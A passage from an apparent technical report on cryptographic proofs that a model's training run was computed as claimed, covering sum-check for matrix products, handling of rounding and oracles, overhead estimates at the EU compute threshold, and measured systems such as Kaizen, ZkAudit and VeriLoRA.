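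Athamnah and colleagues get a short verification time only for circuits with a lot of repeated structure. One of their examples is a smaller circuit applied over and over to its own output, which is also how a training loop is structured. Everything that varies between steps, such as the data, is part of the witness.

A constant error is too high for a certificate. If a check misses a false claim half the time, reducing the error to one in 2^100 takes 100 repetitions and 100 times the prover's work. Holmgren and Rothblum reduce the error to 2^−λ while multiplying the work only by a power of log λ. They arrange the data in λ columns and encode the rows, so that a false claim about the whole makes a constant fraction of the columns false. Then they run a check with constant error on each column. Each column holds about 1/λ of the data, so all the checks together take about as much work as one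 check of everything, and a cheating prover must pass the check on every false column. For λ = 100, however, log λ is about 6.6, its square is about 44 and its cube is over 290, so at ordinary security levels the improvement over plain repetition could be small or nonexistent.

Even the openings were a problem in this model, because the straightforward circuit for picking q positions out of a string of n bits has about q·n gates. In 2022 nobody knew a linear-size circuit for more than a fixed number of positions, and even n·log n gates would have been too many. Holmgren and Rothblum found one with O(n + q·log^3 n) gates in *Linear-Size Boolean Circuits for Multiselection* (2024).

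In a comment on Ron-Zewi and Rothblum, the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich asked what it means to prove "as fast as computing". It is hard for a single prover program to handle every computation in linear time, because imitating arbitrary programs already slows them down by more than a constant factor, and just describing a circuit of S gates takes about S·log S bits. Goldreich therefore lets the proving circuit depend on the original one and compares their sizes. A compiler has to produce the proving circuit, which may take somewhat more than linear time. This seems acceptable for training, because the compiler would need to process only a description of the repeated step.

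None of these theorems gets the multiplicative overhead down to 1 + o(1), a factor that approaches 1 as the computation grows. Holmgren and Rothblum call a prover of size O(S) + poly(λ) the field's "holy grail", and even that allows any constant in front of S. In all the known constructions for bits, the prover encodes a record of the whole computation, and the encoding alone is longer than the record. This does not prove that every method must work this way. Other researchers have made provers highly parallel, which shortens the wait for a proof but doesn't remove the extra work.

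### Proofs that grow with the run

A prover that encodes a whole run at once also has to store it. At one byte per operation, a run at the EU threshold would need ten trillion terabytes of storage. Developers also often don't know in advance how long a run will be, because they stop early or extend it depending on the loss.

In 2008, Valiant proposed a solution to both problems, called incrementally verifiable computation. After step t, the prover makes a short proof that step t was correct and that the prover held a valid proof for step t−1. The second fact is provable because checking a proof is a small computation, which the prover can include among the equations for step t. The latest proof therefore covers every earlier step. The prover can discard the previous proof and the previous step's activations and gradients, and can stop at any time with a complete proof of the run so far. If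 the statement being proved includes a running count of operations, the same proof would show when the run passed a legal threshold.

For large models, including the check adds little to the prover's work. If a run of 10^25 operations has a million steps, each step takes 10^19 operations, so even a check that needed a trillion operations would add only a ten-millionth to the amount to be proved. The prover must still prove the step itself, so incremental proofs solve the memory problem but don't reduce the multiplicative overhead.

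Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, trace later constructions that rest on a standard assumption, the hardness of solving linear equations with small random errors (learning with errors, or LWE). For nondeterministic computations, proof length can grow polynomially with the size of the working memory, which makes the proofs useless if that memory holds an 810-gigabyte model. Deterministic computations avoid this because the prover can represent the memory by its Merkle root. Training is deterministic once the relation fixes the seed, data order and rounding. The prover's work for each elementary step of the computation is still polynomial in the security parameter, which is far from a constant-factor slowdown.

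Weaker assumptions are possible if the auditor does more work. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum, 2026) assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, which is about the least that cryptography can assume. The verifier's time grows only polylogarithmically with the length of the run, but it grows in proportion to the memory, so an auditor would have to do at least as much work as reading the model.

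### Training that asks for outside answers

Some training depends on sources that no circuit can describe, such as human raters who choose the better of two answers, or a website that responds to the model's actions. Theorists represent such a source as an oracle, a black box that the computation can query. The prover can show that it used an answer correctly, but not that the oracle gave that answer. Goldwasser and Kalai cite a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no succinct argument can handle every such computation unless the verifier repeats a large share of the queries. One false answer may change the outcome, and the verifier can only detect it by repeating that query.

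One approach is to consider only robust computations, in which the result can be wrong only if at least a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. For these, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, gave an interactive argument in which the verifier repeats only about 1/ε queries, for a soundness error of 1/2. Goldwasser and Kalai turned this into incremental proofs with about λ/ε repeated queries. If ε is 1%, simple sampling reaches an error of one in 2^100 after about 6,900 queries, which is practical for a run with a million ratings. The verifier must keep a secret key that hides which answers it will check, and the paper proves that a scheme with short parameters and few queries cannot have a deterministic public check.

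Training fits this condition badly. If one rating changes, the gradient changes and the final weights differ, perhaps only in the last digits. A single wrong rating can therefore make a statement about exact weights false. This means ε is about one over the number of ratings, and the verifier has to repeat all of them. Robustness is more plausible for a coarse statement, such as a claim that raters preferred the new model in at least 60% of comparisons when the true share is far lower.

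In Goldwasser and Kalai's other method, the oracle digitally signs each question and answer, and the prover includes the signature checks in the computation it proves. The resulting proof is public, needs no further queries to the oracle, and works even when one answer decides the outcome. This method seems more natural for ratings, since a person asked the same question a year later may answer differently.

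A signature shows who gave an answer, but not that the answer is right. The signer must also be independent of the developer, because a developer with the signing key could sign ratings it made up. If the developer runs the environment itself, as with a program that tests the model's code, it is better to treat the environment as part of the computation and prove it too. The theorem also models the source as a fixed function, which always gives the same answer to the same question. If a rater answers the same question differently on two occasions, the developer has two validly signed answers and can choose between them. Numbering the questions would prevent this if the proof also had to account for every number.

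### Constants and rounding

The theorems for bits do not state the constant in O(S), which a developer would want to know before deciding whether to build such a prover. Part of the constant comes from modelling computation as operations on single bits. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 300 gates, but an AI chip has hardware that does it in one operation. Athamnah and colleagues describe a way to recover some of this loss. A processor with 64-bit words can carry out the same bit operation for 64 separate computations at once, which reduces the 300 gates to roughly five instructions per multiplication. If the linear prover then needed ten gates for every original gate and a hundred repetitions, the overhead would still be a factor in the thousands.

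Cryptography accounts for another part of the prover's extra work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this part when the verifier can reset the prover to an earlier state, as one can with a saved AI model. The prover then needs no cryptographic commitments, because it cannot remember the questions the verifier asked before the reset. Its work is linear in that of the original computation. In a test on hash functions, it ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock, a leading conventional system. The method fails if the prover can store information where the reset doesn't erase it, as a company with its own datacenter can.

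Guan and colleagues also give a reason to prefer proofs without cryptographic assumptions. They cite recent AI-discovered arguments against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about hard problems, and a much faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works if those arguments are right. Some proof systems rely on elliptic curves, so a training certificate made with one of them might stop being convincing while the model is still in use. The attack does not affect constructions that need only a hash function.

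Floating-point arithmetic is provable in principle, since rounding can be written as a circuit of gates. But proving the rounding in every operation takes a lot of computation, so existing systems usually prove a rounded version of the computation in a finite field. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts GKR so that both the prover and the verifier compute approximately. The verifier accepts if the claimed output is within Δ_0 of the exact result and almost always rejects if it is more than a larger margin Δ away. Given accurate gate values, the prover needs O(S·log S) operations.

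The number of digits is a problem for long runs. Das and colleagues prove that precision roughly proportional to the circuit's depth is enough, but not that it is necessary. For a training run 200 million layers deep, their bound would require billions of bits per number even if the constant factor were 1, whereas AI chips often use 16. The "exact result" is also what perfect arithmetic would give, and an honest run that rounds to 16 bits may end up far from it. Applying the protocol to one step at a time would avoid both problems, but the verifier would then have to tolerate a small error in each step, and the known methods for forging a training history all depend on such a tolerance.

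## Theorems on matrix multiplication: extra work of lower order

Under the general theorems, the prover must account for every operation. But most operations in training are part of matrix products, which are much easier to check than to compute. Multiplying two n×n matrices the schoolbook way takes n³ multiplications, but the two inputs and the output together contain only 3n² numbers. If a proof needs work only on those numbers, that work becomes a smaller fraction of the training computation as the matrices grow.

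### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the simplest method of this kind in 1979. Suppose the prover claims that M is the product of A and B:

    A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     M = | 19  22 |
        | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |

The verifier picks a random vector v, say (2, 5), and multiplies it by B to get (40, 54). Multiplying that by A gives (148, 336). The verifier then multiplies v by M, gets (148, 336) again, and accepts. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50 in M, the last result would have been (148, 341).

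The false entry would have gone undetected only if the second number in v had been 0. The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. If an entry of M is wrong and every number in v is fixed except the one that multiplies it, at most one value of that number can make the two sides agree in that row. So if the verifier draws the numbers in v from a finite field with q elements, a false product passes with probability at most 1/q.

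For n×n matrices, the check takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or 3n² multiplications of numbers, and adds no work for the prover. For 2×2 matrices that is 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the product directly. For n = 10,000 it is 300 million instead of a trillion.

*Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (Dumas, 2018) explains that the check extends to any algorithm built from matrix products. The prover sends every intermediate product, and the verifier runs the same algorithm but checks the products instead of computing them. For a training run, the auditor would have to receive and process every activation and gradient. This is too much for an auditor with little computing power, and it would reveal the developer's secrets.

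### Sum-check for a matrix product

The protocol that Thaler published in 2013 avoids sending the intermediate matrices. It first reduces the claim about M to a claim about one number. The verifier picks random numbers x and y, say 3 and 2. The two rows get the weights 1 − x and x, here −2 and 3, and the two columns get 1 − y and y, here −1 and 2. Applying both sets of weights to M gives

    −2·(19, 22) + 3·(43, 50) = (91, 106)
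    −1·91 + 2·106 = 121

The prover applies the row weights to A, which leaves the single row (7, 8), and the column weights to B, which leaves the single column (7, 9). If M = AB, the product of this row and column must also be 121, and 7·7 + 8·9 = 121.

Sum-check now proves the value of this dot product. The prover draws a line through each pair of numbers, 7 + z for the row and 7 + 2z for the column, and sends their product, s(z) = 2z² + 21z + 49. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 49 + 72 = 121. It then picks a random z, say 4, and checks that s(4) = 165 matches the product of the two lines' values there, 11·15.

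Matrices with n rows and columns need log n random numbers for the row weights and as many for the column weights. The resulting vectors have length n, and sum-check halves them in each round:

1. The prover pairs each number in the first half of a vector with the corresponding number in the second half and draws a line through the two. It multiplies matching lines from the two vectors, adds up the products, and sends the sum, a quadratic s(z).
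2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the current claim.
3. The verifier sends a random number r, and s(r) becomes the new claim.
4. The prover evaluates every line at r, which leaves two vectors of half the length.

After log n rounds, each vector has shrunk to one number. The verifier can compute these two numbers itself from A and B, and it checks that their product equals the last claim.

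A false M gives the right number at the start with probability at most 2·log n/q. A false quadratic agrees with the true one at no more than two points, so each of the log n rounds adds at most 2/q, or 2·log n/q in all. For n = 16,384 and the field Thaler used, which has q = 2^61 − 1 elements, the total probability of accepting a false M is at most about 2 in 10^17.

Combining the rows of A and the columns of B takes work proportional to n², because each entry enters the sums once. The later rounds take n + n/2 + n/4 + … work, which is negligible in comparison. This gives Thaler's theorem. If some algorithm multiplies n×n matrices in time T(n), the prover can compute the product and prove it correct in time T(n) + O(n²). The prover may use any multiplication algorithm, because the proof involves only the inputs and the result. If someone found an O(n²) multiplication algorithm, the extra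 work would no longer be of lower order.

In Thaler's tests, a 1,024×1,024 product took 2.17 seconds to compute and 0.03 seconds more to prove. A 2,048×2,048 product took 18.23 seconds and 0.13 seconds more. The extra time fell from 1.4% to 0.7% of the computing time when n doubled, as the theorem predicts. According to *Lecture 5*, a set of slides on the protocol, the prover and verifier exchange only 288 bytes for the larger product, apart from the matrices.

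The percentages are low partly because Thaler's multiplication program was simple. Dumas reports a time of 0.65 seconds for a product of the same size, and 0.13 seconds would be 20% of that. An optimized prover would presumably be faster too. Thaler's multiplications also took about four times as long in the finite field as with ordinary 64-bit integers. A prover can avoid this slowdown by using ordinary integers if they never overflow, because an equation between integers also holds modulo any prime.

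Freivalds' check takes the prover less work than sum-check, but sum-check is easier to chain. At the end of a sum-check, the verifier needs one random combination of the entries of A. If A is itself the product of two matrices, the prover can prove that value with another sum-check instead of sending A. To prove the result of raising a matrix to the power 2^k by repeated squaring, Thaler's prover sends the final matrix and O(k·log n) further numbers, whereas with Freivalds' check it would have to send all k matrices.

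Much of a training run fits this pattern. In plain gradient descent, a random combination of the new weights equals the same combination of the old weights, minus the learning rate times that combination of the gradient. The gradient for a layer's weights is itself a matrix product. If every operation were linear and exact, the prover could therefore work backwards from the final weights to the initial ones.

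### One layer

A linear layer of width d multiplies a b×d matrix of activations, with one row for each of the b tokens in the batch, by a d×d matrix of weights. Training needs three products of this size:

| Product | Matrices | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | activations × weights | 2bd² |
| Gradient for the layer below | incoming gradient × weights | 2bd² |
| Gradient for the weights | activations × incoming gradient | 2bd² |

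Each product involves two matrices with bd entries and one with d². Thaler states the theorem for square matrices, but the same steps work for rectangular ones. The prover's extra work is therefore of order bd + d², compared with 6bd² for training. The ratio of extra work to training work falls as 1/d + 1/b.

The batch size b and the layer width d both have to be large for the extra work to be relatively small. With one token in the batch, the layer multiplies a vector by a matrix, which takes about as much work as reading the matrix, so a proof that also reads the matrix saves nothing. Large training runs avoid this problem because a batch may contain millions of tokens, which makes 1/b much smaller than 1/d.

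### A whole run

None of these theorems covers a complete training run. The following estimate is original to this report and extends Thaler's result by counting matrix entries. Let L now stand for the number of layers and D for the number of training tokens. A standard transformer layer in a language model has about 12d² weights, so the model has P = 12Ld² weights and training takes 72Ld² operations per token.

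The estimate assumes that

- depth grows in proportion to width;
- the number of weights and the number of tokens each grow as the square root of C, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute;
- batches grow at least as fast as the width;
- the prover's work per matrix entry stays constant;
- the matrix products are exact.

The rest is short:

    P = 12·L·d² grows as d³, so d grows as P^(1/3)
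    P grows as C^(1/2), so d grows as C^(1/6)
    extra work grows as C·(1/d + 1/b), so as C/d = C^(5/6)

The exponent depends on how developers scale their models. If they make models wider but not deeper, d grows as C^(1/4) and the extra work as C^(3/4), provided batch size keeps pace with d. If they make models deeper but not wider, or train a model of fixed size on more data, d stays the same and the extra work grows in proportion to C. The extra work also grows in proportion to C if batch size is fixed. Overhead is therefore sublinear only when width and batch size both grow with compute, which is a common way of scaling up.

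A training run at the EU threshold of C = 10^25 operations gives a sense of the constant. With 20 tokens per weight and a width d of 128 times the number of layers, the model has about 289 billion weights in 114 layers of width 14,550, and it trains on 5.8 trillion tokens. For each token, the matrix products in a layer involve about 54d activations and gradients, counting a matrix again each time it appears in a product. The total over the whole run is 5.2 × 10^20 entries, or about 0.76·C^(5/6).

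One operation per entry would take the 16,384-chip cluster described earlier about a minute. The realistic figure is much higher because each entry needs several of the slower field operations. If an entry takes as much chip time as 1,000 training operations, the proof adds about 5% to training, or 18 hours. This percentage falls slowly as training runs grow. A run with 1,000 times as much compute would still have an overhead of 1.6%, and reaching about 0.5% would take a million times as much compute.

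The verifier's share is modest but not tiny. With 16 million tokens per batch, this run has about 360,000 steps and 740 million matrix products to prove. Each product takes about 20 rounds, so the messages total about 350 gigabytes. The incremental proofs described in the previous section could compress these messages.

### What is not a matrix product

Between the matrix products, a network applies other operations that sum-check cannot handle as efficiently. The table counts the values these operations produce in the forward pass, along with the weights updated in each step. The backward pass roughly doubles the counts in the first three rows. The context length, n, is the number of previous tokens the model can use.

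| Operation | Values to prove | Values per training operation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation functions | 4Ld per token | 1/(18d) |
| Normalization | 2Ld per token | 1/(36d) |
| Softmax in attention | nLd/128 per token | n/(9,216d) |
| Optimizer | 12Ld² per step | 1/(6b) |
| Commitments to new weights | 12Ld² per step | 1/(6b) |

An activation function acts on one number at a time. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, which no low-degree polynomial can do. The prover must commit to the input and output, then prove the input's sign, for example by breaking the input into bits or looking it up in a table. This may take hundreds of field operations per value, but the number of values is still proportional to Ld per token, so the total grows as C^(5/6) with a larger constant.

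Normalization rescales the d activations of a token to a standard size. The sum of their squares is a dot product, which sum-check handles well. The prover can supply the scaling factor and show that its square times the mean of the squared activations is 1, to the precision of the number format. This adds one check per token per layer.

Softmax is harder. In attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other, every token gets a score for each earlier token. Softmax takes an exponential of every score to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Attention computes scores separately in each of its "heads", which usually have a fixed width, here 128 numbers, so a model of width d has d/128 heads. With a context of 8,192 tokens, the example model computes about 930,000 scores per token and layer, slightly more than the 790,000 matrix entries counted above. With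 131,072 tokens, there are 19 times as many scores as entries.

The softmax share still falls as 1/d if the context length stays fixed while models grow, but it stays constant if the context grows in proportion to d. Computing the scores and applying the weights adds 12nd training operations per token and layer, so for n = d the total is 84d² operations for d²/128 scores, or one score per 10,752 operations at any model size. If proving each exponential takes 1,000 operations, the overhead stays at 9% however large the run becomes, because each score is a dot product of two vectors with 128 numbers and takes no more work in a larger model. Widening the heads along with the model would restore the sublinear growth.

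The optimizer matters less because it runs only once per step. Common optimizers compute a square root and a division for every weight, which are awkward to prove. But with 16 million tokens in a batch, even 1,000 operations per weight add only about 0.001% to the training computation.

The prover also commits to the changing weights once per step. Sum-check needs a random combination of all the entries, but a plain Merkle tree opens only single entries. Commitments that support such combinations usually encode the data first, in the way described for general computation, and the fastest take nearly linear time. Committing to activations takes more work because there are more of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hashing six arrays per layer at every step would add 0.5–1.5% to the training of a 405-billion-weight model. By the same count, this percentage should fall as 1/d.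 Hashing the dataset takes work proportional to D, which grows only as C^(1/2).

### Rounding

The assumption most at odds with current practice is that the matrix products are exact. Suppose an honest chip computes an entry of M as 50.01 instead of 50 because it rounds. In a finite field, the verifier cannot treat this as close enough, because the check multiplies the error by random field elements. An error of one unit in the last place can then turn into any number, just as a large error can, so the verifier cannot distinguish honest rounding from fraud.

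Rounding adds little work for the prover if it happens once per output. Suppose the exact result of a dot product is 50,347 and the chip stores 503, dropping the last two digits. The prover shows that 50,347 = 100·503 + 47 and that 47 lies between 0 and 99. This takes one extra proof for each entry of M, so the extra work remains of order n².

Chips can work this way with whole numbers. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 2^14 in size, and a sum of 16,384 of these is at most 2^28, which fits in 32 bits. The gradient for the weights adds up one product per token, so with 16 million tokens the sum could reach 2^38, and the chip would have to split it into parts. Integer sums also give the same result in any order. The developer would have to show that training with integers produces an equally good model.

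Large runs use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results within each sum. Multiplying a b×d matrix by a d×d matrix therefore involves about bd² roundings, not bd, and the extra work of a proof that covers each one is no longer of lower order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reject the usual workaround, proving a rounded finite-field version, because that is not the computation the chips performed. The prover could instead commit to the total rounding error in each output and show that it is small. But to find those errors it must also compute the exact product, which takes at least another T(n), so the overhead is again a constant factor.

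Proving exactly what the chips did also requires them to round in a reproducible order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips by 1.6–8.2%, mostly in the backward pass of attention. Better scheduling has since reduced the slowdown, but what remains affects the training computation itself, so it counts as linear overhead unless it shrinks as models grow.

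Alternatively, Freivalds' check can work with ordinary real numbers and tolerate small errors if each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1. When one entry of M is wrong by Δ, flipping the sign of its multiplier shifts the result by 2Δ, so at least one of the two signs leaves a discrepancy of Δ or more. If rounding errors in an honest computation are at most ε per entry, they add up to at most nε in any row. A verifier that tolerates nε will catch any larger error in a single entry at least half the time, and can repeat the check with new random signs to improve those odds.

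Checking every layer this way doesn't guarantee that the final output is correct. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows that any network with standard activation functions has an exact equivalent whose output a dishonest prover can control. The equivalent network has extra channels that hold zeros in an honest computation. Each hidden layer after the first doubles the values in these channels, and the last layer adds them to the output with a weight of about 0.15. In a 20-layer network, an error of 0.001 in these channels at the first layer grows to about 262 and changes the output by 40, enough to move it anywhere between −20 and 20, even though every layer is correct to within 0.001.

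Zamir's theorem concerns running a model rather than training it, and it applies only if the prover can choose the weights. Random initial weights fixed by the seed make this trick harder, but a developer who fine-tunes an existing model could have chosen that model's weights in advance. Every training step begins with a forward pass, so errors there can affect the gradient and then the weights.

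### Approximate sum-check

Tolerance causes a different problem inside sum-check. In exact arithmetic, a false claim stays false after a random challenge or, very rarely, becomes true. With tolerance, a cheating prover can reduce the error a little in every round. Suppose the claim is off by Δ and the prover sends a quadratic that exceeds the true one by Δ·z², which passes the check on s(0) + s(1). If the verifier picks z at random between 0 and 1, z falls below 0.1 one time in ten, and the error then shrinks to less than Δ/100.

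Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, show that this attack has limits. They use the fact that a polynomial of low degree that is large somewhere can be small only on a small part of its range. Their verifier accepts discrepancies up to δ in the first round and smaller ones later, and picks its random values from points spaced evenly around the unit circle in the complex numbers. For v rounds and polynomials of degree k, a claim that is off by more than Δ passes with probability at most

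    v·k/|S| + 2^v · ((v+1)·δ/Δ)^(1/c)

Here |S| is the number of possible challenges and c is roughly 2k. The first term is the usual chance of an unlucky challenge, and the second bounds the chance that the error shrinks below the tolerance. Over the real numbers, c is roughly 3k, so the guarantee is weaker.

For a dot product of vectors with 2^30 entries, Bitan and colleagues calculate that Δ must be 2^111 times δ to limit the chance of a false acceptance to one half, and 2^227 times δ to limit it to one in 2^30. Even with the one-half limit, a verifier who wants to check that a result is right to within 0.001 must set δ to about 4 × 10^−37, and an honest prover must compute the sum at least that accurately.

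Such precision adds little work to the dot product itself, because the extra 111 bits fit in two more 64-bit words per number and only the short vectors need them. The problem arises earlier in Thaler's protocol, when the verifier replaces the matrix M with one random combination of its entries. In a finite field, a false M almost always gives a false combination. Bitan and colleagues point out that no useful approximate version of this principle exists for polynomials in many variables, because such a polynomial can be small over most of its domain and large elsewhere.

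Certificates that anyone can check later need even more precision. When a hash function generates the challenges instead of the verifier, the prover can try many messages in each round until it gets a favorable challenge, reducing the error step by step. Bitan and colleagues' bound for this case, applied to the 30-round example, requires about 6,000 extra bits for a security level of one in 2^100. They also describe an attack that nearly matches the bound, and they conjecture that running many copies of the protocol in parallel would give the same security without the added precision.

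They leave open how to commit to approximate values and how fast an actual prover would be. They also left open how to extend the protocol from sums to whole circuits, which Das and colleagues have since shown. Das and colleagues keep every evaluation point on the unit circle. The original GKR protocol merges two claims about a layer into one claim at a new point, which generally lies off the circle. Das and colleagues instead keep both points and combine the claims in a weighted sum, with a random number from the circle as the weight. They also set the tolerances backwards from the input layer, so that a large output error almost always stays above the tolerance until the last check. But a schoolbook matrix product has about 2n³ gates, so their O(S·log S) prover does more work than the multiplication itself and loses the saving in Thaler's theorem.

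## Measured systems that prove every training step

Working systems avoid the rounding problem by computing each training step in whole numbers and proving that computation, which lets them use sum-check for the matrix products. The rest of the step needs other tools, and running those and making the commitments often takes longer than proving the matrix products.

### One step from start to finish

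The prover first quantizes the step, which means multiplying every number by a fixed scale factor and rounding to a whole number. With a factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.25 becomes 250. The product of two scaled numbers is then too large by a factor of 1,000, so the prover has to divide it by 1,000, and finite fields have no rounded division. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, the paper that introduced ZkAudit, express "b is a/c, rounded" as

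    2a + c = 2c·b + r,   where 0 ≤ r < 2c

For a = 2,718 and c = 1,000, the only solution is b = 3 with r = 436. Earlier provers, built for running models, dropped the remainder, which harms training. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.07, the weight should move by 0.0007, or 0.7 units of 0.001. Dropping the remainder leaves the weight unchanged, while rounding moves it by one unit. In ZkAudit's tests, rounding improved accuracy by up to 11%.

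Sum-check then proves the matrix products of the forward pass, as in Thaler's protocol. Activation functions and softmax need a lookup argument, which replaces a computation with a table. The designer lists every permitted pair of input and output in advance, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. Suppose for simplicity that the table holds the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the network used 3, 1 and 3. The prover commits to the values used and to how often each table entry occurs (once, never and twice). The verifier then picks a random β and checks that

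    1/(β+3) + 1/(β+1) + 1/(β+3) = 1/(β+1) + 2/(β+3)

If the network had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(β+5). No choice of counts can produce that term on the right, so the two sides would almost certainly differ. To look up an input-output pair, the prover first combines the two values into one number using another random challenge. The prover's work grows with the number of lookups plus the size of the table.

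The table has to stay small, but the exponentials in softmax need many digits. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each input into five parts and looks up each part in a table of 65,536 entries. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. For example, e^−3.27 is the product of e^−3, e^−0.2 and e^−0.07, which can come from three tables of ten entries each instead of one table of a thousand.

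Softmax also loses precision easily. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give an example in which the correct results are 1/3 and 2/3. With a scale factor of 1,000, the two exponentials are 500 and 1,000 and their sum is 1,500. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.33 and 0.67, which round to 0 and 1. The prover has to multiply the exponentials by 1,000 again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667.

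Sum-check also covers the matrix products of the backward pass, with more lookups for the slopes of the nonlinear functions. The prover then proves the optimizer's update, commits to the new weights, and folds the step into the running proof. It can fold steps in a chain, as in incrementally verifiable computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, which calls its system VFT, uses a tree instead. The prover merges step proofs in pairs, then keeps merging the results in pairs until one proof remains, so a run of 3,125 steps needs 12 rounds of merging.

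### Systems up to 2024

Later provers handle larger models than the systems of 2023 and 2024 did, but they still use those systems' methods. Garg and colleagues proved a whole training run of logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. An earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model with a general-purpose prover had run out of memory on 2,000 records.

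The prover simulates a group of parties who each hold a random share of the data and compute on it together. It commits to what each party would see, and the verifier checks a few of the parties at random. Rounding takes little work because the parties can reveal a number masked with a random value and cut off its last digits. Used alone, this technique produces a proof as long as the computation itself, so the prover uses succinct proofs for additions and multiplications.

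Garg and colleagues also measured how much of the overhead comes from field arithmetic. Training takes about 1 second in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and 11.5 seconds in the 128-bit field that the proof requires. The proof takes 518 seconds, 45 times as long as training in that field. Checks on the data add 3,690 seconds, though a developer can reuse them for another model trained on the same data. Garg and colleagues did not time a further preparation phase, which needs neither the data nor the model.

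Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, moved to neural networks and to graphics chips. They proved a training step for an 8-layer network with 10 million weights in under a second, using batches of 64 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Their main contribution concerns ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For each input z, the prover commits to its absolute value z' and a sign bit s, and proves that

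    z = z'·(2s − 1)        a = z'·s        g_z = g_a·s

Here a is the output, and g_a and g_z are the gradients with respect to the output and the input. For z = −5, the prover has z' = 5 and s = 0, so the output and the input gradient are both 0. The forward and backward passes use the same sign bit s. The prover must also show that z' isn't negative. Otherwise it could use z' = −5 and s = 1, which satisfy the equations but give an output of −5 instead of 0.

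The prover commits to the values around every ReLU, which splits the network into separate pieces. It can then stack matching operations from different layers and training steps and prove them together, in any order. Stacking N matrix products makes the proof longer than a proof of one product by only about log N.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that chains together proofs of each training step and keeps the proof the same size however long training lasts. Kaizen proves the training of a version of VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million weights. Proving a step with 16 images takes 15 minutes, 24 times faster than with generic methods for chaining proofs. Those 15 minutes are at least 900 times as long as zkDL takes to prove a step for a network with about as many weights, but VGG-11 also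 does far more arithmetic per weight than that network, because it applies each weight at many positions in an image.

ZkAudit produces a separate proof for every batch, so the number of proofs the auditor must check grows with the length of the training run. In its tests on MobileNet v2, another image classifier, proving takes 47.5 seconds per image with a scale factor of 2^12. Each additional bit of precision doubles the size of the lookup tables and nearly doubles the proving time, which reaches 328 seconds at 2^15. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that the computing time for a complete audit could cost as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

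### Large models and decision trees, 2025–2026

Nobody in this line of work has proved the full training of a billion-weight model. Current systems instead prove low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a LoRA rank of 8, the thin matrices have 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The prover doesn't have to prove gradients or updates for the fixed weights, but it still has to prove the forward pass through the whole model and the backward pass through its layers.

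Liao and colleagues, who have since renamed their system VeriLoRA, tested it on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one 80-gigabyte A100 chip and training data from C4, a public collection of English web text. Proving a step with a single text takes 122 to 249 seconds, the figure behind the thousandfold overhead mentioned at the start of this report. That figure excludes the commitments, which take another 156 to 554 seconds. VeriLoRA also relies on elliptic curves, so the possible attack described earlier would apply to its proofs.

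VFT reports much shorter times, 17 to 31 seconds per step with texts of 2,048 tokens. The tests used 200,000 English instruction-answer pairs and another 120,000 in English and Chinese. These times are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's because, as Xia and colleagues note, VFT does not report the size of its base model. VFT also puts the proof at "a few million constraints per step" for moderate text lengths. But in a model of width 4,096, a single activation matrix for 2,048 tokens has 8.4 million entries. The base model may therefore be small, or the proof may leave out much of the fixed network.

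| System | Model | One proof covers | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | Whole run | 70 min | 27 s | Under 350 MB |
| Sun and colleagues, zkDL, 2023 | 8 layers, 10 million weights | 64 images | Under 1 s | – | – |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 16 images, plus all earlier steps | 15 min | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
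| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, ZkAudit, 2024 | MobileNet v2 | 1 image | 47.5–328 s | 0.01 s | – |
| Liao and colleagues, VeriLoRA, 2025 | LoRA on 3–13 billion weights | 1 text | 278–803 s with commitments | 1.9–3.7 s | 136–233 MB of commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, 2025 | LoRA of rank 8 or 16 | 1 step, later merged | 17–31 s | Under 0.2 s for the merged proof | 4–6 MB for the merged proof |

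*ZKBoost* works only for certain models. It covers XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. ZKBoost starts from the finished trees because re-running the training in a proof would be slow, as the prover would have to sort records into branches without revealing the branches. The prover runs every record through the finished trees, works back from the leaves to recover the gradients, and shows that each branching rule was the best one available. It can check all the trees in parallel.

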